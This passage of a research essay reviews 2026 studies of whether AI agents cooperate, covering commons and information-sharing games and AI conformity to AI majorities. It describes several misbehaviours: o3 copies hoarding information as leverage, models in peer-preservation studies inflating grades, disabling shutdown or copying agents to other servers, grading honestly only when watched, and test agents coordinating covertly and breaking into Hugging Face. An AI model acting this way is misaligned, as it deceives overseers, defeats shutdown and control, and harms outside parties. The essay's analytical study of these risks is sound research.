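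If five agents each take 10 units a round, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so each agent can catch 120 units over the whole game. If each tries to take 11, the stock before each round falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, and the fishery collapses in the fourth round, leaving each agent with only 39 units. Slight overfishing, whether from greed or an arithmetic mistake, can therefore destroy the fishery.

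Most groups of models in the original study destroyed the resource. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), they failed mainly because they couldn't work out the long-term consequences of what they took. Better reasoning should help with that problem, whereas in the one-off games it mostly helped models recognize that defecting was to their advantage. The result also depends on the wording of the prompt, since groups did better when researchers prompted each agent to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

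AI agents sometimes recognize a danger to their group and still fail to prevent it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents that share a fishery can write rules for the group as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine agents that catch too much, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the harshest version, the fishery can't feed all five. The agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but voted those rules down. More time to reason only partly helped.

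The same agents sometimes sacrificed others and sometimes themselves, while expressing ethical concern throughout. The researchers could also steer how willing the agents were to make these sacrifices. The experiment is therefore probably better evidence of how people instruct these agents than of any settled concern the agents have for one another.

### When helping takes nothing from the helper

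The most surprising failures to cooperate come from an experiment in which individual and group interests didn't conflict. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of the same model tasks that needed information held by other copies. An agent lost nothing by sending information, which it also kept. The researchers told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

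Ten copies of OpenAI's o3 completed only 17 per cent as many tasks as perfectly cooperative agents would have. The figure was 50 per cent for the weaker o3-mini, 65 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When software answered every request for information automatically, o3 rose to 95 per cent, so it was able to do the tasks, and its main problem was that the copies withheld information from each other. About 39 per cent of o3's private notes included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes.

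A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Explicitly telling agents to send whatever others asked for raised it by 83 per cent. Telling agents to pursue a shared goal seems to be less reliable than naming the cooperative action.

Across the eight models in this study, the correlation between general ability and performance was only 0.16, and Yadav and colleagues conclude that ability doesn't predict cooperation. With so few models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the comparison between o3 and o3-mini is more informative than the overall trend.

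These experiments support the claim that intelligence doesn't by itself produce cooperation, but they don't show that intelligence generally works against it. Capable models defected when defecting benefited them and mostly cooperated when contracts or repetition made cooperating the better choice, which is largely consistent with the dominance argument. The o3 result goes a little further, because the model failed to cooperate even though it had nothing to gain by refusing.

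How much a model cooperates also depends on the setting. The o1 model contributed more when Li and Shirado gave it more points to start with, and *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) links cooperation to the size of the payoffs. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) argues that researchers should test models in specific settings instead of treating cooperation as a stable property of each model.

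### Do AI systems favour one another over people?

If AI systems had some loyalty to each other, they might ally against humans more easily than their separate goals would suggest. There is weak evidence of such loyalty.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models went along with a majority that contradicted the right answer. They did so 13.3 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about the majority, and 17.4 per cent when it consisted of other AI systems rather than humans. The rate also rose, to 16.4 per cent, when the researchers assigned the model and the majority to the same arbitrary group, so most of the effect seems to come from sharing a group of any kind. People show a similar but much larger effect. In a 1990 study, their conformity rose from 32 to 58 per cent.

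A more direct test is whether one AI system will protect another from its human owners. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) gave eight models routine office tasks that would lead to another AI agent's shutdown. In one task, the model had to grade the other agent's work, which was bad enough to fail. All eight models sometimes interfered, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown setting or copying the other agent to a different server. They did so more often when the other agent had been a helpful colleague, in up to 99 per cent of runs. Dawn Song, who led the research, told *Fortune* that the instructions never mentioned protecting the other agent.

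*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, confirmed the general pattern in five of the models. It then replaced the agent facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as the AI agent, so they seem to have been reluctant to harm a colleague of either kind rather than showing solidarity with other machines in particular.

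This slight concern for others is mildly encouraging for human survival because it might extend to people, but the models deceived their supervisors to act on it, which is a bad sign for human control. Greater ability had no consistent effect on this behavior. In one family of models, larger versions generally protected colleagues less. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash interfere more, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 interfere less.

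Distrust can also come from humans. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,552 people played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They trusted and cooperated less when they knew the other player was a language model. In an assurance game, this distrust could prevent cooperation even if the AI system were willing to cooperate.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

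In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a very difficult cybersecurity task broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Investigators from the evaluation organisation METR (2026) and from Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 later took part in the attack.

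According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents formed a hierarchy with its own management rules. The agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, so it handed its work to a newer agent with more resources, and the newer agent assigned jobs to the others. An AI system that accepts being replaced may be less likely to resist its owner, but here accepting replacement helped an unauthorised project continue.

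The incident shows that AI agents can organise on a large scale without being told to, even when their developer tries to keep them apart. This makes it more reasonable to treat many copies of one system as a single player, as Salib and Goldstein do. But near-copies of a model don't all make the same choice. About 500 of the agents on the board didn't join the attack, and OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents in total.

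The Hugging Face breach is much weaker evidence about agents with different goals than about agents with the same goal. Underhill (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that one internal research model was behind most of the activity. Its copies were working on the same test, so they didn't have to divide anything they all wanted for themselves or trust a partner that might gain by betraying them. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so versions meant for the public might have behaved differently.

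Sharing a design isn't enough to produce cooperation either, since the copies of o3 withheld information from one another despite having the same instructions. The agents in July may have behaved differently because they could use each other's discoveries to make progress on their own test, whereas a copy of o3 gained nothing by helping.

### From games to coexistence

The points in these games have no value outside them, so a model that gives up 100 points doesn't lose any computing power or come closer to being shut down. Its goal in the game comes from the prompt or from habits it learned in training. The games are therefore weak evidence of what a system with lasting goals of its own would do to protect those goals.

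The games are also famous, and Tewolde and colleagues, who found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, suspect that this is partly because it appears so often in the models' training text. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models were not just repeating the literature, since the matches ended at random and included opponents that no earlier study had covered. But tit for tat and its rivals have been well known for decades, so a model could recognise an opponent's strategy and recall the usual advice, which it could not do when deciding whether to coexist with humans.

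Most of the models also learned from similar text and went through similar training. If they cooperate with each other, it may be because they picked up the same habits, which systems with very different designs might lack.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In the experiments on protecting other agents, some models graded honestly when they thought people were watching and cheated when they thought nobody was. Cooperation under observation is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave once human supervision no longer constrained it.

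Behaviour in games may still help predict behaviour at work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links how models play such games to how well they work together on scientific tasks, so it makes sense to run the games before assigning agents to a team. But agents on a research team can't take control and eliminate their colleagues, so these results may not predict how an AI with that power would treat humans.

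The danger in Salib and Goldstein's model comes from an attack that ends the game for the other side, and most of the experiments don't allow one. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* notes that earlier simulations had never given one agent the right to take everything left in a shared pool. It introduces a version that does, but all the players are still AI agents. To test whether cooperation among AI systems protects people, an experiment would also need to include someone outside the group whose property the agents could benefit from taking together.
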